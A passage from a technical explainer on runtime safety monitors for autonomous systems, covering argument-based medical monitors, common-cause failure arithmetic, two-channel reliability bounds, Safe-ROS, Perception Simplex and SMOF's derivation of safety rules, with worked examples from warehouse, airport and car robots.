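Any answer that counts against the proposal becomes a new argument, and the program can apply the same questions to it. The Guardian's objection about the ulcer and the reply about the inhibitor both come from the question about assumptions. The reply challenges the objection because the objection depends on the assumption that the patient takes nothing to reduce acid.

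### Dung's rules for deciding which arguments stand

Once the agents have exchanged their arguments, they need a way to decide who has won. In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a method that depends only on which arguments attack which, not on their content. An argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and an attack relation, which is a list of pairs (X, Y) meaning that X attacks Y.

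An argument is acceptable with respect to a set of arguments S if, for every argument that attacks it, some member of S attacks the attacker. A set is admissible if none of its members attack each other and every member is acceptable with respect to the set. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. Its members are the arguments that are accepted together at the end of the debate.

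The aspirin case needs three arguments, and a fourth shows how the result can change again:

- A: Prescribe aspirin, because it will prevent clots.
- B: Do not prescribe aspirin, because the patient has had gastritis, takes nothing to reduce stomach acid and could get an ulcer.
- C: Prescribe a proton pump inhibitor, because it will prevent the excess acid.
- D: Do not prescribe the inhibitor, because the patient has had a severe reaction to it.

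| Arguments on the table | Attacks | Preferred extension | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | {A} | Aspirin |
| A, B | B attacks A | {B} | No aspirin |
| A, B, C | B attacks A, C attacks B | {A, C} | Aspirin with the inhibitor |
| A, B, C, D | B attacks A, C attacks B, D attacks C | {B, D} | No aspirin and no inhibitor |

In the third row, the set {A, C} is admissible because A and C do not attack each other, nothing attacks C, and C defends A by attacking B, its only attacker. B cannot join this set. It cannot form an admissible set alone either, because it has no defence against C. In the fourth row, D defeats C, which was A's only defence.

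This last result shows a difficulty with using the method for safety. The debate has correctly ruled out aspirin, but the patient still has a dangerous risk of clots and no treatment. Atkinson and colleagues deal with this by starting the debate with an argument for doing nothing. Every proposed treatment attacks that argument, and the program is not allowed to accept a result in which it survives.

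Their version of the case shows how hard this can be to avoid. The program evaluates two drugs besides aspirin. Clopidogrel costs more than the hospital's budget allows. A made-up rule excludes streptokinase because it has only a 30% chance of working in a patient aged 72, and the rule requires more than 75%. The ulcer rules out aspirin, so the only remaining option is to do nothing. The program can then search for another argument, which leads it to the inhibitor, or reassess which values matter most.

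Dung's original method doesn't account for values, so Atkinson and colleagues use an extension that does. An attack on an argument succeeds unless the people concerned rank the value behind that argument above the value behind the attack. If the hospital ranks efficacy above cost, the objection to clopidogrel's price fails and the patient can have the drug. If the hospital ranks efficacy above safety, the warning about the ulcer fails as well, and the patient gets aspirin without protection.

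Whoever sets this ranking has a great deal of power over the monitor. A ranking that puts safety first, which seems the obvious choice for a Guardian, cannot decide between the risk of an ulcer and the risk of a clot if both are simply labelled as safety. The designers would need finer distinctions, for instance by severity, or a doctor would have to choose.

### What reasoning adds, and what it costs

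The Guardian's clearest advantage is that it can repair a plan. In the aspirin case, a refusal would have protected the patient's stomach but left the clots untreated, while the revised plan deals with both. The ability to repair a plan matters most where no safe state exists. A small change also disrupts treatment less than blocking it would.

The reasons behind an objection also help people. If the record of gastritis belongs to another patient, a doctor who sees "history of gastritis" in the argument can spot the mistake, which a refusal without reasons would hide. But designers have to choose to show the reasons. Fox and Khan mention a symptom checker from Britain's National Health Service, written in PROforma, that could have explained its advice, but its designers apparently decided that the public did not need the explanation.

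The Guardian is harder to verify, however, than a safety bag whose rules can only refuse commands. Adding a rule to such a bag can never make it allow a command that it refused before, so an assessor who has confirmed that one rule blocks a certain danger does not have to check it again when the list grows. Adding an argument to the Guardian can reverse an earlier decision in either direction. In the table above, adding C turned a refusal of aspirin into permission, and adding D turned it back into a refusal. The assessor therefore has to consider how arguments combine, and 20 arguments that may each be present or absent give more than a million combinations.

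For some hazards, a fixed limit is better than a monitor that can be swayed by argument. Hammond and colleagues recall fatal accidents in which staff injected the wrong dose of methotrexate or another drug into the fluid around a patient's spinal cord. No argument should be enough to allow such a dose, so a designer could place a few fixed limits after the Guardian as a last check. Plan revision also resembles the fault correction by artificial intelligence that the IEC's 1997 draft advised against.

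The Guardian also depends on medical knowledge, which is much less settled than the rules for setting a railway signal. Fox and Thomson argue that nobody can prove a computer's medical knowledge to be clinically complete or objectively correct. Tools can find contradictions and gaps, and experts can review the content, but research often shows that earlier practice was useless or even dangerous. A Guardian with outdated knowledge would reason just as consistently but reach the wrong conclusion. And if the treating agent and the Guardian read the same patient record, both will miss gastritis that isn't recorded there.

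Wrong advice can do more damage than no advice, at least when people rely on it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* covers an experiment in which 120 participants prescribed drugs in simulated cases, with or without computer alerts. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* gives these error rates:

| Type of error | Without alerts | With correct alerts | With incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
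| Overlooking a problem with a prescription | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Avoiding a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

In the first row, the alert system failed to flag a real problem, and participants overlooked the problem far more often than they did without any system. In the second, it warned about a safe drug, and most participants followed the warning. The experiment used simple alerts, so it doesn't show whether a Guardian's explanations would make its errors easier to notice or make people trust it more.

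Finally, arguing takes time, because Drama may have to query separate sources on treatments, hospital policy, safety, cost and efficacy, as well as the patient's record. Atkinson and colleagues note that an efficient method exists for working out the winning arguments once the program has resolved any circular attacks, so most of the delay would probably come from gathering the arguments and, in the Guardian's case, exchanging messages. A prescription can usually wait a few seconds, but a warehouse robot moving at 2 metres per second travels a metre in half a second, and its monitor has to brake before this process could finish. For such machines, a Guardian would be more useful for checking plans in advance, while a simpler monitor controls the brakes.

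### No reported clinical trial of the Guardian

Modgil and Fox present their work on the Guardian as still in progress. They describe a medical scenario, the theoretical questions it raises and the technical requirements they hoped to derive from it, but report no clinical trial. Fox and colleagues had tested successive versions of ASPIC's general agent design on two medical scenarios, with only a few agents interacting. They concluded that its components seemed general enough to reuse, but wanted considerably more experience before saying so firmly.

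Fox's group tested its decision-support software with doctors. In *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services*, Patkar, Hurt and colleagues (2006) asked 24 breast clinicians to work on cases with and without a web-based system that helped them assess suspected cancer. The clinicians departed from the guidelines 60 times out of 120 without the system and 16 times with it. This is good evidence that such software can help doctors follow guidelines. But the doctors still made every decision, so the experiment did not test whether one agent can catch the hazards in another agent's plan.

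## How the monitor is separated from the core system

One incomplete patient record can mislead both the treating agent and the Guardian. Such a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both the core system and its monitor, can start in anything they share. Separating them adds expense or weight, or reduces performance, so designers have to choose where separation is worthwhile.

### What the two can share

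For the warehouse robot, a designer could check eight things that the navigation software and the monitor might have in common:

| Shared element | What can go wrong with both at once | What separation costs |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Both enforce a speed limit that somebody misread | A second analysis that starts from the hazards |
| Developers | The same people forget, in both programs, that a person may be lying on the floor | A second team that knows the robot well enough |
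| Hardware | The processor hangs, and both programs stop | A second computer, with its wiring and maintenance |
| Software | A bug in a common library corrupts both distance calculations | Different libraries or languages, and staff who can maintain both |
| Sensors | A smear on the scanner's window hides a person from both | A second sensor, and a rule for when the two disagree |
| Data | A settings file gives too small a wheel diameter, so both underestimate the speed | A second source that somebody has to keep up to date |
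| Power | A blown fuse switches off both while the robot is still rolling | A second supply, or brakes that close without power |
| Path to the actuators | The motor controller stops accepting commands, including the monitor's command to stop | A separate brake or power switch |

Shared power is often the easiest of these to make harmless. If springs press the brakes shut and electricity holds them open, a power failure stops the robot even though it also disables the monitor. The standard's two variants of the monitor differ in hardware, since a diverse monitor may run on the core system's computer.

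A second team of developers helps less than one might expect. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) cites experiments in which separately developed versions of a program did not fail independently, because situations that are hard for one team to handle tend to be hard for others too.

Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and each of two programs fails in 10% of the hard ones and in none of the others. Each program then fails once in 1,000 situations. If their failures are independent within the hard situations, both programs fail in 1% of those, or once in 10,000 situations overall. The second program still cuts failures by a factor of ten, but multiplying the two overall failure rates would predict one joint failure in a million situations, which is too low by a factor of 100. The same concern applies to a guard that runs on the same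 language model as the agent it checks.

### The arithmetic of a common-cause failure

A demand is an occasion when action is needed to prevent harm. Suppose the core system fails dangerously once in 1,000 demands, and the monitor misses one in 100 of those failures. If the monitor's misses are independent of what went wrong in the core system, harm occurs once in 100,000 demands.

Now suppose that 5% of the core system's failures also blind the monitor, perhaps because they start in a sensor that both use. These failures alone let harm through 5 times in 100,000 demands. The monitor works normally on the other 95% and misses one in 100 of them, which adds another 0.95 per 100,000. The total is about 6 in 100,000, six times the figure for independent failures.

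In general, if the core system fails with probability *p*, a share *s* of its failures blinds the monitor, and the monitor misses a share *m* of the rest, the probability of harm per demand is *p* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*). With *p* at one in 1,000, this gives the following numbers of harmful failures per 100,000 demands:

| Share of core failures that also blind the monitor | Monitor misses 1 in 100 of the rest | Monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest |
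|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 20.1 |

Without common causes, a monitor that is ten times better makes the system ten times safer. If 5% of failures are shared, the same improvement reduces the total only from 6.0 to 5.1, while halving the shared failures reduces it to about 3.5. When *s* is larger than *m*, spending on separation usually improves safety more than spending on a better monitor.

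*s* is hard to measure. In this example, shared failures occur once in 20,000 demands. To show with 95% confidence that they are rarer than that, a test would have to run about 60,000 demands without a shared failure. Designers therefore tend to argue from the design, by tracing what the monitor and the core system have in common.

### A small monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Two systems there can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code had no faults, so the system was required to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system does much less, needs no software, and is simple enough that someone might reasonably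 claim it has no design faults.

Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it will never fail in a way that matters for safety. Let *a* be the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let *b* be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. The probability that the whole system fails on a demand is then at most *a* × *b*.

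The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect, because otherwise at least one channel works. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby's proof assumes that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. The probability of system failure is then the probability that the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. They can multiply these two probabilities because imperfection is a fixed property of the simple channel, the same for every demand. Knowing that the simple channel has a flaw therefore doesn't change the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand.

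A *b* of one in 100 would express how much doubt remains about whether the simple channel has any relevant flaw. In the arithmetic above, the monitor was known to miss some failures, and one in 100 was the share it missed.

The result assumes that *a* and *b* are known, but an assessor has to estimate them, and doubt about one can raise doubt about the other. For example, if the complex channel fails a test because its developers misread the requirements, the assessor has reason to suspect the simple channel too. Littlewood and Rushby account for these doubts with a separate probability *C*, for faults that defeat both channels at once. The bound becomes *C* + (1 − *C*) × *a* × *b*.

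They suggest one in 100,000 for *C*, which is also the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause failures. With one in 1,000 for *a* and one in 100 for *b*, the total is about 2 in 100,000, half of it from *C*. If both channels improved to one in 10,000, their product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would stay just above one in 100,000. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues still treat dependence between an assessor's beliefs as a problem to solve in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

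This argument is a reason to keep the monitor small enough to verify. A claim that the monitor is perfect covers every possible demand on it, so it needs evidence that does the same. A proof can provide that, and proofs are much easier for a short program. A proved monitor can still be imperfect if its specification is wrong. A single failure in testing during the final assessment would disprove the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby would then have the developers replace the whole channel.

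Their figures are informed judgements. They concede that nobody had experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection, and say they chose one in 100 to be very conservative. The number the formula produces is less useful than its implications for design, which are that the monitor should be simple and that designers should look hard for common causes of failure.

### Unwanted activations

At Sizewell B, either of two systems can shut down the reactor, so having a second system adds another way to shut it down unnecessarily. Littlewood and Rushby analyse these unwanted activations separately and extend the analysis to aircraft, where the core system performs all the operational functions and a monitor can only raise an alarm that takes the core system out of service.

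They bound the rate of each kind of failure:

- Misses occur at most at the rate *M*₁ + *F* × *b*₁. *F* is the rate at which the core system violates a safety requirement, and *b*₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting this.
- Unwanted activations occur at most at the rate *M*₂ + *G* × *b*₂. *G* is the rate at which an imperfect monitor would raise needless alarms, and *b*₂ is the probability that it is imperfect in this respect.

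*M*₁ and *M*₂ cover failures in whatever the core system and the monitor share, such as sensors. The total risk is the sum of each rate multiplied by the loss from that kind of failure.

The core system's reliability does not appear in the second formula, because the monitor itself creates this risk. The second formula can also require a more reliable monitor than the first. Littlewood and Rushby consider one in 1,000 good enough for *b*₁, because a monitor at that level removes most of the core system's dangerous failures. For *b*₂ they mention one in a million, unless false alarms have minor consequences or testing has shown that *G* is low.

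On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went through a series of stalls. One of its monitors was set to classify any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor's false alarm triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover control.

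The monitor had followed its rule exactly, so proving its code correct would not have prevented this. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution, and that the aircraft needed a more fault-tolerant data connection or a better way of combining its sensor readings.

### The only path to the actuators

However well a monitor detects hazards, it can block an action only if it sits on every path by which commands reach the motors or brakes. The practical way to arrange this is to send all commands through a single path.

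Suppose the warehouse robot also has a docking program that drives it the last metre to its charger. If the docking program sends commands straight to the motors, a monitor that checks only the navigation software's commands cannot stop the robot from backing into someone at the charger. The same is true of commands from a remote control or a maintenance tool added years later. If all commands must pass through a single gate in front of the motors, the monitor can check them there, including those from programs its builders did not know about.

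A monitor with its own brake doesn't need access to the core system's commands, because it can stop the robot by a second path, much as either of two systems can shut down the reactor at Sizewell B. The brake has to be stronger than the motors, and the core system must not be able to release it. But a brake can only stop the robot, not block one command and allow the next, or hand control to a backup controller.

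The gate delays every command, and it can break. If it sticks shut, the robot stands still, and if it sticks open, the monitor can no longer block commands, perhaps without anyone noticing. The pump controller in Risknowlogy's example limits the danger of a gate stuck open, because its monitor has to reopen the gate for every cycle.

An alarm must also reach its recipient. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers were meant to move fuel between the tanks, and the one in charge calculated the right pump commands but could not send them. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the flight warning computer ignored this device unless both fuel computers had failed, and it did not count them as failed.

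The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had better data than the separate device. But the designers created a common cause of failure by making the alarm depend on the health of the computers it was meant to check. The investigators recommended that the device always be able to trigger the warning.

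### Safe-ROS, a verified stop for an inspection robot

Safe-ROS, the design for robots that inspect nuclear sites, puts a gate of this kind in front of the motors. Benjumea and colleagues built it as two subsystems on the AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled commercial robot. The first subsystem carries out the inspection with standard ROS navigation packages, which estimate the robot's position, plan a route and issue velocity commands. The second, the safety system, is one small agent written in Gwendolen, a language for programs that act on explicit beliefs and plans.

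The two subsystems meet at a program called the interceptor:

1. The robot's LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams, publishes a scan. Both subsystems read it.
2. Code around the agent finds the shortest distance in the scan. If it is below 5 cm, the code gives the agent the belief "too close".
3. The agent has a single plan, which responds to this belief. It sends a stop signal and then adds the belief that the robot has stopped.
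4. The interceptor receives the navigation software's velocity commands. It normally passes them on unchanged, but after a stop signal it sends the motors a velocity of zero instead.

The researchers verified the agent and the interceptor separately. A model checker confirmed that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes that it has stopped.

This property is weaker than the safety requirement because the tool cannot express deadlines, so the property uses "eventually" where the requirement uses "immediately". During a delay of a tenth of a second, a robot moving at half a metre per second travels 5 cm. The agent's belief that it has stopped also comes from its own plan, which adds that belief right after sending the signal, without measuring wheel motion.

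Benjumea and colleagues rewrote the interceptor's main logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool. They used the tool to prove that the output is zero velocity whenever somebody has requested a stop, and that commands otherwise pass through unchanged. The robot runs a Python version, so the proof applies only as far as the two versions match.

Neither proof establishes that the interceptor is the only path to the motors. ROS by default lets any program publish velocity commands, so the developers have to make sure that the motors accept commands only from the interceptor. The interceptor also lets commands through unless the agent has sent a stop signal. If the agent crashes before sending one, the navigation software's commands still reach the motors. An interceptor that blocked commands unless the agent kept confirming that all was well would stop the robot after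 such a crash, but it would also stop the robot whenever a confirmation came late.

In the trials, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return to its start. In a simulated nuclear waste store, the navigation software often took it so close to walls and objects that the agent stopped it. The researchers adjusted the navigation settings to keep routes out of unsafe areas, but the agent still had to step in several times. In a laboratory with cones and barrels, they moved some obstacles away from their mapped positions and moved others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time an obstacle came within the limit.

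The trials are good evidence that the stop works when the rest of the system is working, though the paper doesn't give the number of runs. They didn't test the separation, because the researchers injected no faults. The two subsystems use different programming languages, but they share the robot, the LiDAR, the computer and some ROS packages. Benjumea and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and want separate processors and redundant sensors in a final version. They also acknowledge that a simple hardware cut-off could enforce the present rule. The agent would be justified for more complicated responses, such as guiding the robot back to a door.

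### Shared perception, the hardest thing to separate

The core system and the monitor in Safe-ROS share a LiDAR, so a fault in it would blind both. A second LiDAR would help, but a mistake in interpreting sensor data can spread to both just as easily. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor method for filtering false spikes out of one kind of sensor data. Littlewood and Rushby point out that Airbus's flight controls use diverse software, but this filter had no diverse backup.

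Machine learning makes the problem worse. Masson recounts that the security robot that drove into a fallen toddler had failed to detect him. A monitor that relied on the robot's own list of detected people would not have braked either, because the child was not on it.

The monitor could have its own perception, but this is hard to keep simple enough to verify because simple programs are bad at recognising people. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* that developers use machine learning mainly because they cannot write down the desired behaviour as explainable logic. If the monitor also uses machine learning, it is as hard to verify as the system it checks.

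*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by giving the monitor a simpler task. To avoid a collision, a car has to detect and locate an obstacle, but it doesn't have to identify it. The paper examines four fatal crashes of cars under automated control for which public investigation reports exist. In each crash, the system had failed to detect an obstacle or had ignored it. The obstacles were two trucks, a crash barrier and a pedestrian.

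Their monitor uses an older geometric method, which separates obstacles from the ground by the angles between neighbouring laser points. Because the method involves no learning, the researchers could work out when it is guaranteed to succeed. It detects any obstacle whose height is at least *kx* + *c*, where *x* is the distance and *k* and *c* depend on the sensor and the settings. The monitor then compares the obstacles it detects with those detected by the learned perception system. If the learned system has missed an obstacle that the car could hit before stopping, the monitor brakes.

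Under this condition, the highest safe speed is √((*dL*)² + 2*dD*) − *dL*, where *D* is the distance available for stopping, *d* is the car's deceleration and *L* is the monitor's reaction time. For the back of a car, 0.75 metres high, the researchers calculate a limit of 17.71 metres per second, or 64 km/h. This speed corresponds to a stopping distance of only about 21 metres, although the LiDAR in their simulation reaches 100 metres. They assumed a reaction time of 0.01 seconds. The slowest computing times they measured add up to nearly 0.05 seconds, which would lower the limit to about 17.4 metres per second.

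Bansal and colleagues tested the method on real recordings from Waymo, which operates self-driving cars. In 16 clear-weather scenes, 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of them with the monitor's detections. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the monitor had detected these too. In 153 cases the label was larger than the real obstacle or out of place, and in ten the method had split one vehicle into two.

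The absence of misses among 7,565 obstacles is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of the obstacles are the same vehicle in successive frames and the system's designers judged the doubtful cases themselves. Without these problems, it would normally suggest a miss rate below about one in 2,500. In simulation, the designers made the learned perception miss a car ahead. The monitor prevented collisions as effectively as braking from the very start when the vehicle was below the speed limit, but was less effective above it.

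The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, so a pedestrian who steps into the road is outside it. It also depends on a working LiDAR. Strict separation has another cost, because a monitor that knows only that something is nearby brakes for harmless things. In Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, part of the same group measured this cost in a driving simulator. They placed an obstacle that the learned perception missed in the next lane, close to the car's own, and ran each design ten times:

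| Design | Completed routes | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driving system alone | 10 of 10 | None |
| With a strictly separate monitor | 1 of 10 | None |
| With a monitor that also uses the learned lane detection | 7 of 10 | None |

When the obstacle was in the next lane, the separate monitor treated it as if it were in the way and made an emergency stop. With the lane markings, the monitor could locate the obstacle correctly and usually only eased off the accelerator. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned system without a monitor crashed in all ten runs, while both monitored versions stopped in time.

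Letting the monitor use a learned output goes against ordinary safety practice, so Bansal and colleagues specify which ones it may use. They draw the driving software as a graph in which arrows show how faults can spread. The monitor may use a function if no chain of arrows connects it with obstacle detection in either direction. This allows lane detection but rules out a step that prepares images for obstacle detection, because a fault there could both hide the obstacle and cause an error in the monitor.

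Even the permitted kind of sharing adds risk when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane fault alone leads to an unsafe action with probability 0.1, an uncaught obstacle fault leads to one with probability 0.5, and a lane fault makes the monitor miss the obstacle fault with probability 0.4. When both detections fail, the probability of an unsafe action is 0.10 with the separate monitor, 0.28 with the monitor that uses the detected lanes, and 0.55 with no monitor. Bansal and colleagues accept this increase because the original guarantee never covered two simultaneous faults.

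How much this matters depends on how often the two functions fail together. The definition of independence rules out one function feeding into the other, directly or indirectly, but allows both to depend on a common source. In the tested system, one learned model detects both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and LiDAR data. Glare or a flaw in the model could make it miss a stopped car and misplace the lane at the same moment, and the monitor might then ignore that car as traffic in the next lane. The experiments assumed working sensors and correct lane detection, so they don't show how often this would happen on a real road.

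## How the safety rules are derived

A monitor with its own sensors and its own connection to the brakes still needs rules for when to brake. Researchers at LAAS-CNRS say engineers usually write such rules case by case, and they developed SMOF, the Safety Monitoring Framework, to derive them systematically. An engineer lists the hazards, turns each one that the monitor could prevent into a condition that must always hold, and describes what the monitor can observe and do. A program then searches for rules that maintain each condition while still letting the robot do its work.

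### From a list of hazards to a safety invariant

Masson applied SMOF to a robot, from the French company Sterela, that measures the brightness of airport runway lamps. The robot works at night and holds a light sensor out to one side, 15 to 20 cm above the lamps, while driving at up to 1.4 metres per second. An operator supervises it from the end of the runway but cannot see it.

The team analysed the robot with HAZOP-UML, which applies HAZOP's guide words to diagrams of the robot's missions. For example, applying the guide word "other than" to the step "load map" gives the case in which the operator loads the wrong map, which could lead the robot into a forbidden area. The diagrams contained 47 messages and 24 conditions, and applying the guide words to these produced 1,623 possible deviations. The team interpreted 226 of them, judged 97 to have some severity, and ended up with ten hazards.

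The monitor handles only four of the ten hazards. Operating rules cover five others, for example by requiring the control tower to confirm that no aircraft will use the runway. The robot's mechanical design addresses the last one, debris falling from the robot.

A safety invariant is a condition that must always hold for a given hazard to be avoided. In SMOF, it is a logical formula over variables that the monitor can observe. The hazard "dangerous velocity" translates directly into *v* < *v*max. Another hazard, that the runway could not be cleared of the robot for an emergency landing, had to be reformulated. The team first planned for the robot to drive itself away, but they would have had to certify the navigation, the battery and everything else it needed to do so. They decided that the operator should fetch the robot instead, which requires knowing where it is. Since the robot regularly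 transmits its position, the invariant became "the robot must not move if the communication is not operational". Masson points out that no method exists for this kind of reformulation, so it depends on the engineer's expertise.

### The stopping distance as a safety margin

For the warehouse robot, the hazard is hitting somebody while moving. If *d* is the distance to the nearest obstacle and *v* is the robot's speed, the invariant is "*d* > 0 or *v* = 0". A monitor that braked only at *d* = 0 would brake too late, so it needs a safety margin, the distance from a violation at which it must start to act.

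Suppose the robot drives at 2 metres per second, the monitor and brakes take 0.2 seconds to react, and the robot then slows down by 1 metre per second every second. It travels 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 metres before it starts to slow down and 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres while braking. The margin is therefore 2.4 metres, so the rule is to brake whenever *d* ≤ 2.4. In general, the margin is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration.

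The next table shows what happens when the reaction is slower or the floor is slippery. The last column gives the speed at which the robot would hit a stationary person if the monitor kept the original margin of 2.4 metres.

| Situation | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Margin needed | Impact speed with a 2.4 m margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 0.4 m | 2.0 m | 2.4 m | None |
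| Reaction takes 0.5 s | 1.0 m | 2.0 m | 3.0 m | 1.1 m/s |
| Slippery floor halves the deceleration | 0.4 m | 4.0 m | 4.4 m | 1.4 m/s |
| Both | 1.0 m | 4.0 m | 5.0 m | 1.6 m/s |

If a monitor cannot measure how slippery the floor is, its designers have to set the braking distance for the most slippery floor the robot might meet. The robot then brakes 4.4 metres from an obstacle even on dry concrete.

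A fixed margin would also make the robot useless in an aisle, where some shelf is always within 2.4 metres. The margin given by the formula shrinks quickly as the robot slows, from 0.7 metres at 1 metre per second to about 0.23 metres at half that speed, so a slow robot can approach a shelf. SMOF compares variables with fixed thresholds, so an engineer would enter a few speed ranges, each with its own margin.

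The table assumes that the person stands still. For the runway robot, Masson's team allowed for pedestrians walking at 5 km/h. A person walking towards the warehouse robot at that speed covers 3.1 metres in the 2.2 seconds the robot needs to stop, which raises the margin to about 5.5 metres.

The rule also assumes that the monitor can detect a person at the edge of the margin. If somebody steps out from behind a shelf 1 metre ahead, the robot hits them at about 1.7 metres per second even though the monitor brakes at once. A larger margin would not help. The robot has to pass such corners at no more than 1.2 metres per second so that it can stop within a metre, and enforcing that limit requires another invariant.

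Reaction time can change during operation too. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) analyses a warehouse robot at Amazon Robotics with the same top speed of 2 metres per second. In one scenario, operating 50 robots in a system designed for 20 raises the delay from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At full speed, this adds 0.32 metres to the stopping distance, although no part has failed.

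Negri also sets a limit of 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person. This limit needs its own margin. With the brakes assumed above, a robot at full speed would have to react 3.9 metres from the person to slow to 1 metre per second by the 2-metre boundary.

### Safety and permissiveness as exact requirements

To search for rules automatically, SMOF needs a model with few enough states for a computer to examine them all. One of its case studies concerns a factory robot from the German company KUKA, which has an arm on a moving platform. The arm must not be extended when the platform exceeds a maximum speed. The model has three classes of speed and two arm positions, which makes six states:

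| | Low speed | Speed within the margin | Speed above the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm folded | Safe | Warning | Warning |
| Arm extended | Safe | Warning | Catastrophic |

A catastrophic state is one that violates the invariant. A warning state is one from which the robot could enter a catastrophic state in one step. Low speed with the arm extended counts as safe because the engineer has ruled out the speed jumping from low to above the maximum without passing through the margin.

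An intervention removes some of the possible steps. Braking, for example, removes the steps to a higher speed, but it works in time only if the speed has just entered the margin. Blocking the arm removes the steps that extend it, but only if the arm is still folded. A strategy assigns interventions to the warning states.

SMOF's requirements are written in computation tree logic, which describes the possible futures of a system. In this notation, A means "on every path", E "on some path", G "always" and F "eventually".

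- **Safety** is AG(¬*cata*). On every path, the robot never enters a catastrophic state.
- **Universal permissiveness** is AG(EF(*s*)) for every non-catastrophic state *s*. Whatever has happened so far, the robot can still get to *s*.
- **Simple permissiveness** is EF(*s*) for every non-catastrophic state *s*. The robot can get to *s* from its initial state, but an intervention may later make this impossible.

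An emergency stop that lasts until somebody resets the robot can satisfy simple permissiveness, but not universal permissiveness, which SMOF requires by default.

If the KUKA monitor can only brake, it can ensure safety by braking whenever the speed enters the margin. But then the platform can never exceed the maximum, even with the arm folded, which is harmless, so the strategy is not permissive. If the monitor can also lock the arm, SMOF finds exactly one strategy. The monitor brakes if the speed enters the margin while the arm is extended, and locks the arm if it is folded and the speed is in or above the margin.

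With two interventions, each warning state has four options (neither, the first, the second, or both), so three warning states give 4³ = 64 possible strategies. SMOF arranges these as a tree and assigns interventions to one warning state after another. At each step it calls NuSMV, a model checker, and abandons any branch that cannot lead to a solution. If the exhaustive version of the search finds nothing, the model has no solution. A faster version may miss solutions.

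The engineer repeats this for every invariant and then merges the strategies to look for conflicts. Masson's example is a car with one rule to brake when the car in front is too close and another to speed up when the car behind is too close. In heavy traffic, both rules may apply at once.

This kind of model contains no probabilities, so a strategy has to block every step into a catastrophic state, however unlikely. *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot* (Stefanakos, Calinescu and Douthwaite, 2022) instead uses probabilistic model checking to derive a safety controller for a mobile robot that works alongside a human operator.

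### Four invariants with no acceptable solution at first

For the KUKA robot, Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016), in *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, report 100 deviations with some severity, from which the analysts derived 13 invariants. The monitor could handle seven of these. Masson's thesis re-examines two of the seven along with the four from Sterela:

| Robot | Invariant | First result | Change |
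|---|---|---|---|
| Sterela | Stay below a maximum speed | Acceptable: brake within the margin | None |
| Sterela | Do not move without communication | Acceptable: stop when the connection fails | None |
| Sterela | Do not enter a prohibited zone | Safe but not permissive | Simple permissiveness only |
| Sterela | Do not collide with an obstacle | Safe but not permissive | A new sensor and a new intervention |
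| KUKA | Do not extend the arm at high speed | Safe but not permissive | An arm lock |
| KUKA | Do not tilt a gripped box too far | Not safe | A weaker invariant, or a gripper lock |

The monitor's only intervention at the prohibited zone was a full stop. A stopped robot stays the same distance from the zone, so it stays in the warning state. The team accepted this, so somebody has to move the robot and restart it.

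The collision invariant was harder because the runway robot works in a warning state. It has to keep driving with a lamp under its sensor, and a full stop near every obstacle would end the mission. The two original laser scanners could not distinguish a low lamp from a standing person. The team therefore added a third scanner higher up and an intervention that keeps the robot from turning towards the lamps. With these, SMOF found a strategy for a model with one obstacle and 16 warning states.

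A more realistic model with several obstacles had 94 warning states, which allow about 4 × 10⁵⁶ strategies. The thorough search did not finish in a reasonable time, and the fast one ended after four minutes without a result. Masson then wrote the rules by hand, following the strategy from the simpler model, and NuSMV confirmed that they were safe and universally permissive. Checking a strategy is far easier than finding one, so the model checker remains useful for models too large to search.

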